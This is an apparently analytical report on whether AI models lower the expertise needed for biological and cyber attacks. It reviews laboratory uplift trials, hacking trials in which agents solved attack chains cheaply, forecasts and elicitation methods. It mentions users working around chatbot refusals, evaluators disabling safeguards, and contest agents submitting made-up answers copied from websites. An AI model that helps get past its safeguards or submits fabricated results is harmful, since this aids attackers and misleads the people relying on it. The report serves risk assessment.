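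The last row of the table may matter most for the expertise floor. Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a trained biologist, with individual runs ranking between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the human participants. If the biologists added almost nothing, a novice who only passed the request to the model might have done equally well. Five runs are too few to establish this, the agent had extra tools, and Anthropic did not include a group of novices. But the result fits what Zhang and colleagues found with weaker models and less expert users.

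A second Mythos Preview trial asked ten similarly trained biologists to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders judged none of the plans to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without questioning them. Specialists could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, so the model had not closed the gap between people with a general biology doctorate and experts in the right field.

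Anthropic's later assessments are less reassuring. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could help with known weapons but had not crossed its threshold for novel ones, and said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models. It thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, concludes that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but still could not replace rare experts.

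*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that the conclusion about experts depends heavily on tests that require a lot of human work. Such tests are slow and tend to have few participants. Unlike a score on a fixed test, they also leave room for judgement about what counts as replacing an expert.

Anthropic's trials of Mythos Preview used a version without refusals, which most customers would not have. The same distinction applies to Anthropic's newest model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

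Other companies have published a good deal of evidence about models working alone. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, against 54% for experts. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Meta ran a trial with novices for its Llama 4 models, which anyone can download, but published no figures.

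### Gains for novices and for experts

In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts' accuracy improved more than three times as much as students' with GPT-4, but this doesn't by itself show that experts benefit more from AI, because the two groups used different versions of the model. Only the experts had a version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. OpenAI found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The student group was also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did as well as experts without it.

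Some evidence points the other way. More than a dozen specialists tried Mythos Preview for Anthropic, and several independently said it helped most in the areas they knew least about. One cautioned that this might be an illusion, because people are worse at recognising mistakes outside their own field. On Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4, the median rating of the model's help was 2, meaning that it saved meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4.

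Novices in the Scale AI and SecureBio trial gained 23 percentage points on the virology test, and Anthropic's biologists gained 27 points on their protocols, but the tasks, models and marking differed, so comparing the gains doesn't settle the matter. A useful trial would give novices and trained biologists the same tasks and the same unrestricted model, and also test the model alone. If all three did equally well, the minimum skill needed for those tasks would no longer include biological training.

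Training could still matter for the physical work that follows the computer tasks. Hong and colleagues found no significant overall gain from AI when novices did this work themselves.

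## Biology trials in the laboratory

Written tests don't measure hands-on laboratory work, so they can underestimate or overestimate the minimum expertise needed. A beginner may contaminate a sample even with a flawless procedure. But a beginner whose experiment fails because of a faulty procedure may also ask a model what went wrong and try again. Only a laboratory trial can show which effect is larger, and Hong and colleagues describe the trials before theirs as rare and either very small or short.

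### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the small trials, held at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five, chosen at random, could use the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, while the other five could use only the internet. Both groups had to make laboratory bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. This common procedure takes about three days, and each day's work depends on success the day before.

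On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who had no AI. Most failures came on the second day. The numbers are far too small to establish an effect. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were bound to succeed, at least three of those four would still be in the AI group by chance about a quarter of the time. One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt, bringing the totals to four and two, although the paper gives the internet group's total as three. A specialist helped anyone who got stuck, so the participants would probably have done worse alone.

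The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. They had expected beginners to prefer a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, but early volunteers found it distracting and went back to reading text. Its answers also repeatedly included instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. ChatGPT o1 seemed to avoid this problem, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down. An expert grading the same answers on paper might have given credit for the extra detail.

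Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy, since people without AI could mostly complete it with some help. They recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, divided into segments so that someone who fails the first can still attempt the second. Because people differ so much in aptitude and motivation, they also recommend collecting detailed records of each participant's progress instead of pursuing statistical significance.

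A very hard task, though, can leave a trial with too few successes to compare if almost nobody finishes without AI and the AI helps only a little. This happened in the much larger Active Site trial.

### The Active Site trial

The 153 novices in this trial worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked AI tools on their devices. Participants knew which group they were in, but the people judging their work did not. Two couriers collected both groups' samples and shuffled them together before the scientists measured them.

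The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid with a pipette, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), using cells to produce a virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together they resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used was harmless and could not reproduce by itself, and the organisers chose unrelated materials for the different tasks so that nobody would assemble anything dangerous.

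The organisers gave participants safety training and a goal for each task, but no procedure. Participants had to find one, work out how to use the equipment, and pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (the DNA assembly) and virus production. The rates below come from Hong and colleagues and from Active Site's summary.

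| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row represents four people with models and five without. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though cell culture comes close. If models made no difference, a lead at least that large would appear about 6% of the time. Participants with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, which is a statistically significant difference. However, the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks,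 and excluding people who dropped out weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, so the plentiful results for the easier tasks help estimate the effect on the harder ones. The estimated gain on a typical task of this kind is about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the core sequence the estimate is 1.32-fold, even though the raw count slightly favoured the internet group. The assumption is doubtful because, judging by the chat logs, AI models were much more useful for cell culture than for cloning.

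The models look somewhat more helpful when partial progress is counted. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the control group got that far. The results for these steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, and the first step was only to report having started. An analysis that accounts for the order of the steps puts the probability that models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Models may therefore have helped beginners get started, which a count of finished tasks barely reflects.

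Participants were not very impressed with the models. Those with access sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as a helpful resource more often than any single model. The comparison is a little unfair because people who found AI helpful could split their answers among several models. But watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

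Judging from the logs, poor advice on cloning may be one reason for the disappointing results. Models could give usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models sent in their first request for cloning materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to ask for the right ones.

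### The forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median forecast was for 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, were the most accurate, with medians of 8% and 16%, and the 30 biosecurity experts fell in between. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain.

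Virologists overestimated how many beginners could do the work without AI, even though they know best how hard it is. Perhaps they had forgotten how long it took them to learn. The trial's planners made a similar mistake when they assumed cloning success rates of 58.5% without models and 85.5% with them. They therefore expected AI to help most on the task where it seems to have helped least.

The result changed the forecasters' opinions about danger only a little. They had also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, they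 put the risk at 0.7%. This fivefold uplift only roughly doubled their original estimate, presumably because much of the risk doesn't depend on what novices can do.

### What the null result can exclude

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what any AI safety evaluation measured and what claims that supports. The Active Site trial measured how many novices finished three tasks in eight weeks, and nine did. With so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have reversed the comparison.

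The 95% range for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 12% in the share of novices who finished.

The trial can exclude a large absolute gain. The range for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better, while the median forecasts implied a gain of 15 points. The forecasts also implied a ratio of 2.25, which the trial cannot exclude. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would finish, but whether they were wrong about uplift depends partly on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio.

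The trial is more informative about the expertise floor than about uplift, because the floor depends on the success rate rather than on the difference between groups. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which suggests a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%. If the floor requires more than about a 13% chance of success, it was above the novices' level for these tasks, with these models and this much time. But if a 5% chance is enough, novices may have met it without AI, since five of the 76 people in the internet group finished.

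Neither conclusion applies directly to making a weapon. Participants had a ready-equipped laboratory, did a simplified version of the cloning, and did not have to use the product of one task in the next. Active Site also notes that the virus is generally considered easier to make than influenza. But the eight-week limit was tight. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and it took 45 days for half of the internet group to get that far, compared with 31 days for half of the group with models. Some of those who never produced a virus may have been held back more by the time limit than by a lack of laboratory skill.

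### The reanalysis of the cloning task

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat logs to check whether manual skill was the obstacle, as many readers thought the trial had proved. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on a decision in the cloning task that needs only a computer. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set and a suitable method for combining them.

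The original analysis understated how often people with models chose the wrong materials. Of the 77 people in that group, 60 requested materials and 56 of those requested the correct ones, but only 12 of the 56 completed the task. Many of the 56 had also requested incorrect items, and their notebooks showed that they often used those instead. Mistakes at the bench may therefore not explain all 44 failures.

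Rodriguez and colleagues therefore counted what each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 had used the wrong materials and another four had used the right materials with the wrong method. Only 29 had reached the manual step with a plan that could work, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Under the original coding, the success rate at the same step was 21%. In the logs, models had frequently given incorrect advice, which accounted for a good part of what had looked like clumsiness.

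The 41% is probably too high an estimate of novices' manual ability, because people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench than those who did not. Classifying people by their last attempt could also exaggerate the effect of bad plans, because someone who started with the right plan, carried it out badly and then switched to a wrong one would count as a planning failure. As a rough upper estimate, if all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group (32%) would have completed the task instead of 12. In the trial, 18% of the internet group succeeded.

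Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better. The second finding may matter more for the skill floor, because beginners often don't know which details a model needs. A model could lower the floor if it can work out what a confused beginner is asking, but not if it gives good advice only in reply to an expert's question. Neither finding shows that novices with a newer model would finish the task, since they would still have to follow the advice and do the manual work.

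### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The reanalysis bears on an older argument about whether tacit knowledge keeps biological weapons out of beginners' reach. Those who think it does point out that much laboratory work depends on touch, habit and judgement, which people usually learn from colleagues. If so, improving written advice should have little effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues take a version of this view, saying that the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge. Professionals' experience is at least consistent with this view. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. This is weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because experiments are slow for other reasons too.

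Others think the barrier is already low. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The most direct reply to the tacit knowledge argument came from SecureBio in October 2026. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They arrange these skills by how long they take to learn:

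| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are a real barrier for novices, but claim that the simplest route to misuse does not require them. They argue that the basic skills are well documented, take weeks to learn, and often leave room for mistakes. They point to the roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022, the 7,500 students who compete each year to engineer biological systems in the iGEM contest, and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

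Most of these examples don't fully answer the objection, because degree students and many contestants have teachers, and critics say teachers are how tacit knowledge gets passed on. The Active Site trial is a better test because nobody taught the participants. Without AI or a teacher, 78% of them learned to pipette accurately and 55% kept human cells alive through the whole task, which Hong and colleagues say challenges the belief that cell culture has to be learned from a mentor. This fits SecureBio's account of the easier skills. The low success rates for cloning and virus production could mean that tacit knowledge becomes decisive in longer procedures, but bad advice or lack of time could also plausibly explain them, and the trial can't show which explanation is right.

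The remaining disagreement is mostly about which skills a particular weapon would require. If making it only requires following a known procedure carefully, a patient beginner could learn the skills in months. If the procedure tends to fail in unfamiliar ways, the beginner needs either years of experience or a model with good judgement.

Current models do not yet seem to exercise that judgement reliably. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, so an operator who knew which hint to give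 would still have an advantage. These decisions were in drug discovery and genomics, though, and following an established procedure should require less judgement than planning new research.

### Repeating the trial with newer models

Active Site intends to repeat its trial. METR, which evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's organisers, says companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for an eight-week trial. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using them to check whether the quicker tests run in between are accurate.

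This arrangement assumes that a company can correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards if it hosts the model, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. METR also recommends preparing safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because they can take months to build.

The trial cost $1.9 million. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so money is probably not the main obstacle. Finding staff is harder, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year. Trials of expert teams attempting new designs would be even harder to run. Adding another model for existing participants to use is comparatively easy.

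The quicker tests are also becoming more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. Such a test could show whether a model recognises a failed experiment, but not whether a beginner would think to ask the model about it.

When Parry and colleagues surveyed the forecasters again, the median prediction was that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in 2030. The forecasters made these predictions before the reanalysis, which gives some reason to expect higher success rates, at least for cloning. The predictions remain untested. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future studies.

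## Hacking trials with people and with agents

A beginner in biology still has to handle the cells, however good the AI's advice is. Most hacking happens entirely on computers, so an agent can carry out an attack instead of explaining one, and researchers can give people and agents the same task. RAND did this in 2026 and produced the most direct evidence so far that the minimum expertise needed for such a task has fallen.

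### The trial with chatbots

For the trial that the AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned, Aguirre and colleagues used three attack chains, each a series of questions that together made up a complete attack on a practice system. The chains covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Participants had eight hours. Those with AI used chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

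Random assignment made this a stronger test than an earlier one at Meta. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes how 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security, worked for an hour with a search engine, then for another hour with both the search engine and Meta's Llama 3 405b model. Because everyone worked without the model first, practice could have increased the measured uplift and tiredness could have reduced it. Even the non-experts were technical staff familiar with the Linux command line.

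In the RAND trial, most of AI's effects on whether participants finished a chain were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues see this as a possible sign that AI narrows differences in skill, but the trial was too small to tell. If the tiers were equal in size, each combination of tier and AI access had about 39 people. Chance could easily produce a 10-point difference between two groups of that size, and the 13-point gap between the two gains has a margin of error of about 30 points. Technical participants may also have had less to gain because more of them could finish without AI.

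Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either. Comparing only finishers can also understate the gain from AI. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would raise the AI group's average.

Aguirre and colleagues call the help that novices got with the opening questions "onboarding" uplift. An invented example shows why this help may add few completed attacks. Suppose a chain has six questions, and each person has a 50% chance of passing each of the first two and a 30% chance of passing each of the other four. AI raises the chance to 90% on each of the first two but doesn't help with the rest. The share of people who reach the third question rises from 25% to 81%, but the share who finish rises only from 0.2%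 to 0.7%. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each question would finish 74% of the time. A skill floor defined by completed attacks can therefore stay unchanged while people make visible progress, then drop suddenly once the hardest steps become easy.

Refusals slowed people down, and about a fifth of those with AI needed three or more follow-ups. But half of the people with AI got no refusals, and nearly everyone still failed the harder chains, so refusals can't be the main reason for the failures. The trial did not compare the same models with and without safeguards, so it cannot show how much faster people would have been with an unrestricted chatbot.

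### The retest with an agent

For the retest, Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, and it solved all the challenges for less than $20. Both models were publicly available, unlike Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that got most of the attention at the time.

RAND had watched people at two levels of skill fail the harder challenges with the leading chatbots of August 2025. By April 2026, an agent could solve the same challenges for an operator who contributed no expertise. For those chains, the skill floor seems to have fallen from above the technical tier to at or below the novice tier in about eight months. Other evidence for a falling floor usually lacks either the measure of human skill or the comparison over time. A benchmark can show that new models solve harder tasks than old ones, but not how much skill those tasks demand of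 a person. Human trials do measure what people can do, but only with the models available at the time.

Solving a challenge once doesn't mean solving it every time, but at these prices an operator whose agent fails can simply run it again.

The main skill the operator still needs is the ability to install and run the program. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some people without a technical background may find this daunting, but they expect it to become easier quickly, partly because a chatbot can explain the installation. They also think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many systems with known but unpatched flaws "very soon, if not now". Such attackers used to depend on malicious code that more skilled programmers had written, but an agent can write it on demand.

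The researchers also saw one model use progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, which saved time and money. They warn that an owner who only partly repairs a hacked system may leave it easier for the next agent to attack. An agent that starts from a partly hacked system also has an easier task than the human participants had, so including such a run in an evaluation makes the agent look faster and cheaper than it is.

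### What the comparison mixes together

The retest changed the model, the scaffold and the operator at once, so any of them could account for some of the improvement. Experiments that vary only the scaffold can isolate its effect. Several other tests suggest that better models account for much of the improvement.

AISI runs models without human help on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in the title solved its hardest range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* covers similar tests by the security company Forescout. In Forescout's earlier tests, 93% of models failed to develop an exploit. All of the 2026 models completed both of its flaw-finding tasks,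 and half produced a simple exploit by themselves. Forescout concludes that some public models now lower the skill needed for an attack without elaborate prompting. It sells security products, so it benefits if the threat looks serious, but its results point in the same direction as AISI's.

A better model may not be enough without good agent software. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran four agent programs, each with three Claude models, on the same 17 hacking challenges. The programs did about equally badly with the weaker models but differed sharply with the strongest one. If RAND's challenges behave the same way, the new models and the agent software each increased the other's effect, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

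The effect of changing the operator is harder to assess. The RAND researchers left hacking knowledge out of their prompts, but they still knew the challenges were solvable and could recognise a hung process. A novice might have given up or interrupted a run that was going well. On the other hand, typing a plain request and waiting takes little skill.

Some real beginners have already run agents, with mixed results. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes cases from picoCTF, a large online hacking contest run by Carnegie Mellon University. In 2026, some participants left agents working unsupervised, and the agents submitted made-up strings copied from websites that claimed to hold the answers. Several participants, who had not known where their agents were getting the strings, later contacted the organisers to contest their disqualification or to ask them to get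 the false answers taken down. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, but it shows a kind of failure that a researcher watching the screen would probably catch. A false answer does little harm in a contest that allows further guesses, but an attacker who sets off an alarm may not get another chance.

Neither the people nor the agents in RAND's two studies faced defenders, so the lack of defenders doesn't bias the comparison between them, but it does limit what we can infer from it about real attacks. Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, though such tests cost more and their results depend on how good the defenders are. They also point out that AI may be making defenders more capable, which a test of offence alone doesn't measure.

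The length of the attack matters too. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Opus 4.6, one of the two models that solved RAND's chains, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the attack in three of its ten attempts. So by April 2026 the minimum skill needed for RAND's challenges had fallen, but an untrained person with a public model probably could not yet have taken over even a weakly defended company network from start to finish. AISI noted that the range had no active defenders and did not penalize models for actions that would trigger security alerts.

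That limit did not last long. AISI built another range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier range, no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But a setup error gave the model a head start, and again no security team was watching. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a novice could do with the public version.

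Safeguards protect only models that stay on a company's servers, because an attacker can run a downloaded model without any company's refusals. AISI found that the leading downloadable models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applies to RAND's challenges, then during the second half of 2026 downloadable models would have caught up with the models in the retest.

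### When AI narrows differences in skill

An operator with little skill has more to gain from AI, but may also use it badly. Studies of hacking have found both effects, sometimes in the same data.

*Script Kiddie Uplift* gives some evidence of narrowing. Che and colleagues divided each of their eight tasks into steps and had experts check that the steps were feasible. They first tested ten models from mid-2025, most of which produced complete, working code. Then 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with code from a model and others with only the internet. Novices with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

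A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less clear. It estimated a 59% chance that a random person with the code would do better than a random person without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, which is compatible with no effect. As in RAND's trial, making progress also doesn't mean finishing, and completing an extra step doesn't reduce the skill needed for a whole attack unless people can also complete the remaining steps.

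Among those who tried tasks both with and without the code, people below the 60th percentile closed on average 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this may be chance, because if the ranking came from the tasks they did without the code, people who had an unlucky attempt would tend to do better on the next one even without help. Che and colleagues' result still agrees with the hint of narrowing on RAND's easiest chain, and both concern novices using 2025 models.

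The Hack The Box contest of November 2025 is much larger but harder to interpret. Teams had 72 hours for 36 challenges, and people supervised the agents on the AI teams. In Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, the advantage of the 120 teams with agents over the 958 human-only teams depends on which teams and which measure one looks at:

| Teams compared | Advantage in solve rate | Advantage in speed |
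|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

Agents helped the strongest teams least when measured by the ratio of solve rates, but most when measured by speed. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* reports that the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. But the speeds come only from teams that solved a given challenge, so they have the same weakness as RAND's figures for finishers.

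The ratios also exaggerate how much the advantage shrinks towards the top. A team that goes from solving 5% of the challenges to 16% more than triples its rate but gains only 11 percentage points, while one that goes from 50% to 85% gains 35 points with a ratio of only 1.7. Agents may therefore have added more solved challenges for strong teams than for weak ones, even though the ratio was smaller. The best teams also had little room to improve, since the top human-only team solved all 36 challenges, four more than the best team with agents.

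A more serious problem is that Hack The Box sorted teams by their contest rank, which depended on their use of AI as well as their skill. The top AI teams were those that did best with agents, and they may not have been the best hackers beforehand. A capable team whose agent got stuck would have been placed among the weak ones. If the company applied the percentages separately to each group, the top 5% of AI teams was only six teams.

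Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, although Hack The Box calls the contest a controlled comparison, so people who connected an agent may have been more committed than those who signed up to have a look. About 73% of the AI teams that attempted a challenge completed at least one, compared with 46% of human-only teams. Among teams that completed at least one, the solve rate was 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams, a ratio of 1.7. A good part of the AI teams' overall 3.2-fold advantage therefore reflects the difference in how many teams completed any challenge. AI could have helped beginners get started, or casual human-only teams could have dropped out.

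Hack The Box sells security training and in its report advises companies to invest in such training. The company therefore benefits from the conclusion that agents are most useful to skilled people. This is a reason to give the report's figures more weight than its headline advice about retraining staff, but not to dismiss the figures, some of which are evidence against that conclusion.

Tang and colleagues' study of a 24-hour university hacking contest helps explain the mixed results because it measured knowledge of hacking separately from experience with AI. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study and used a chat assistant that recorded their messages. Participants who knew little about hacking but had often used AI for it scored competitively. Some with a fair knowledge of hacking and little experience with AI solved few challenges. The groups were small and people rated their own expertise,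 so these patterns from one contest can't be used to estimate how much each kind of skill helps.

Experts gave the assistant technical details and got better results, while novices often sent vague requests and then repeated them in the hope of a better answer. Tang and colleagues conclude that people's prompts limited results more often than the models' reasoning did. A few participants with almost no knowledge of hacking did much better by using the assistant to learn what they were missing.

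The researchers' own agents, which chose what to try next, did not have this problem. The best one scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96. If a novice could have started that agent with one command, they would have beaten nearly every team, including those with experts.

How much AI narrows differences in skill therefore probably depends on how much the operator still has to do. With a chatbot, the operator chooses the next step, describes the problem and notices mistakes, all of which are easier for someone who knows the field. When an agent can finish the task alone, an expert can add little. Expertise should matter again on tasks slightly too hard for the agent, because an expert can supply the missing idea or stop the agent when it is wasting time. The same agent could therefore close the gap between novices and experts on easy challenges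 and widen it on hard ones.

Results from the picoCTF hacking contest fit this explanation at the easier end of the difficulty range. Kearns and colleagues found that between 20% and 26% of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge in 2021, 2023 and 2024. In 2026, nearly half did. Chatbots were already widely available in 2023 and 2024, so the jump came only with the models and agents of the past two years. The contest does not record who uses AI, but typical hard challenges were solved within five minutes of the opening, down from about 40 minutes the year before. This suggests AI use rather than leaked answers, because past leaks produced bursts of correct entries later in the contest.

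Experience from earlier contests also helped less. Of the participants who returned for a second contest before AI tools were common, 84% improved their percentile rank, compared with 41% of those who returned after 2023. Kearns and colleagues suspect that some of the later group relied on AI without learning much. A simpler explanation is that percentile ranks are relative, so returning participants rank lower when newcomers suddenly improve. The later group was also larger and probably less specialised.

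In picoCTF 2026, the top 50 teams all solved every challenge and finished with identical scores, so the contest could not distinguish between their skill levels. The RAND retest has the same limitation. Once an agent solves every challenge, an expert operator can improve only time and cost. Testing whether expertise still helps would require randomly assigning novices and experts to work with or without the same agent, on targets that the agent cannot yet break into alone.

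## How prompting, fine-tuning and refusals change the result

The RAND researchers needed only plain requests to get complete attacks out of Claude Code. On harder tasks, the result can depend heavily on who runs the test, because elicitation is itself a skill. Evaluators who do too little of it will place the expertise floor too high, but very skilled ones may place it too low, because they report what an expert can get out of the model.

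### Two measurements of the same model

Suppose an evaluator asks a model one question in a plain chat window, gets a muddled answer and concludes that the model can't help. An attacker who asks more clearly, gives the model a web browser and tries ten times might still succeed. This difference in results is called an elicitation gap, and here it exists because the evaluator made too little effort.

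If a team spends a month building an agent around the same model and completes the task, the team has shown that the model can do it, but not that a beginner could get the model to do it. Even simple tests can overstate what beginners achieve, because in a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using models often scored lower than the models did alone.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes more elaborate techniques, such as having copies of a model criticise each other's work. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. AISI notes that attackers differ in their ability to apply these techniques, their knowledge of the field and the computing power they can afford.

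A study of the floor therefore needs a best-effort measurement, in which skilled evaluators get as much out of the model as they can, and a typical-user measurement, in which people of known skill use it in their own way. Suppose the required success rate is 50%, novices succeed 10% of the time, and the best-effort team succeeds 80% of the time. The floor is above the novices' skill level today, but if someone puts the team's methods in a program anyone can run, it could fall to that level without any change to the model. If the best-effort team had succeeded only 15% of the time, sharing its methods would pose much less danger.

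### How much each level of effort adds

In 2024, METR published guidelines on elicitation that sort a model's failures by how easily someone could fix them. Some failures are spurious, such as when a bug cuts off the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or an agent submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. METR recommended that evaluators fix these and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success. Other failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. METR recommended that evaluators try to reduce these on a set of practice tasks, but count any that remain in the final test as failures.

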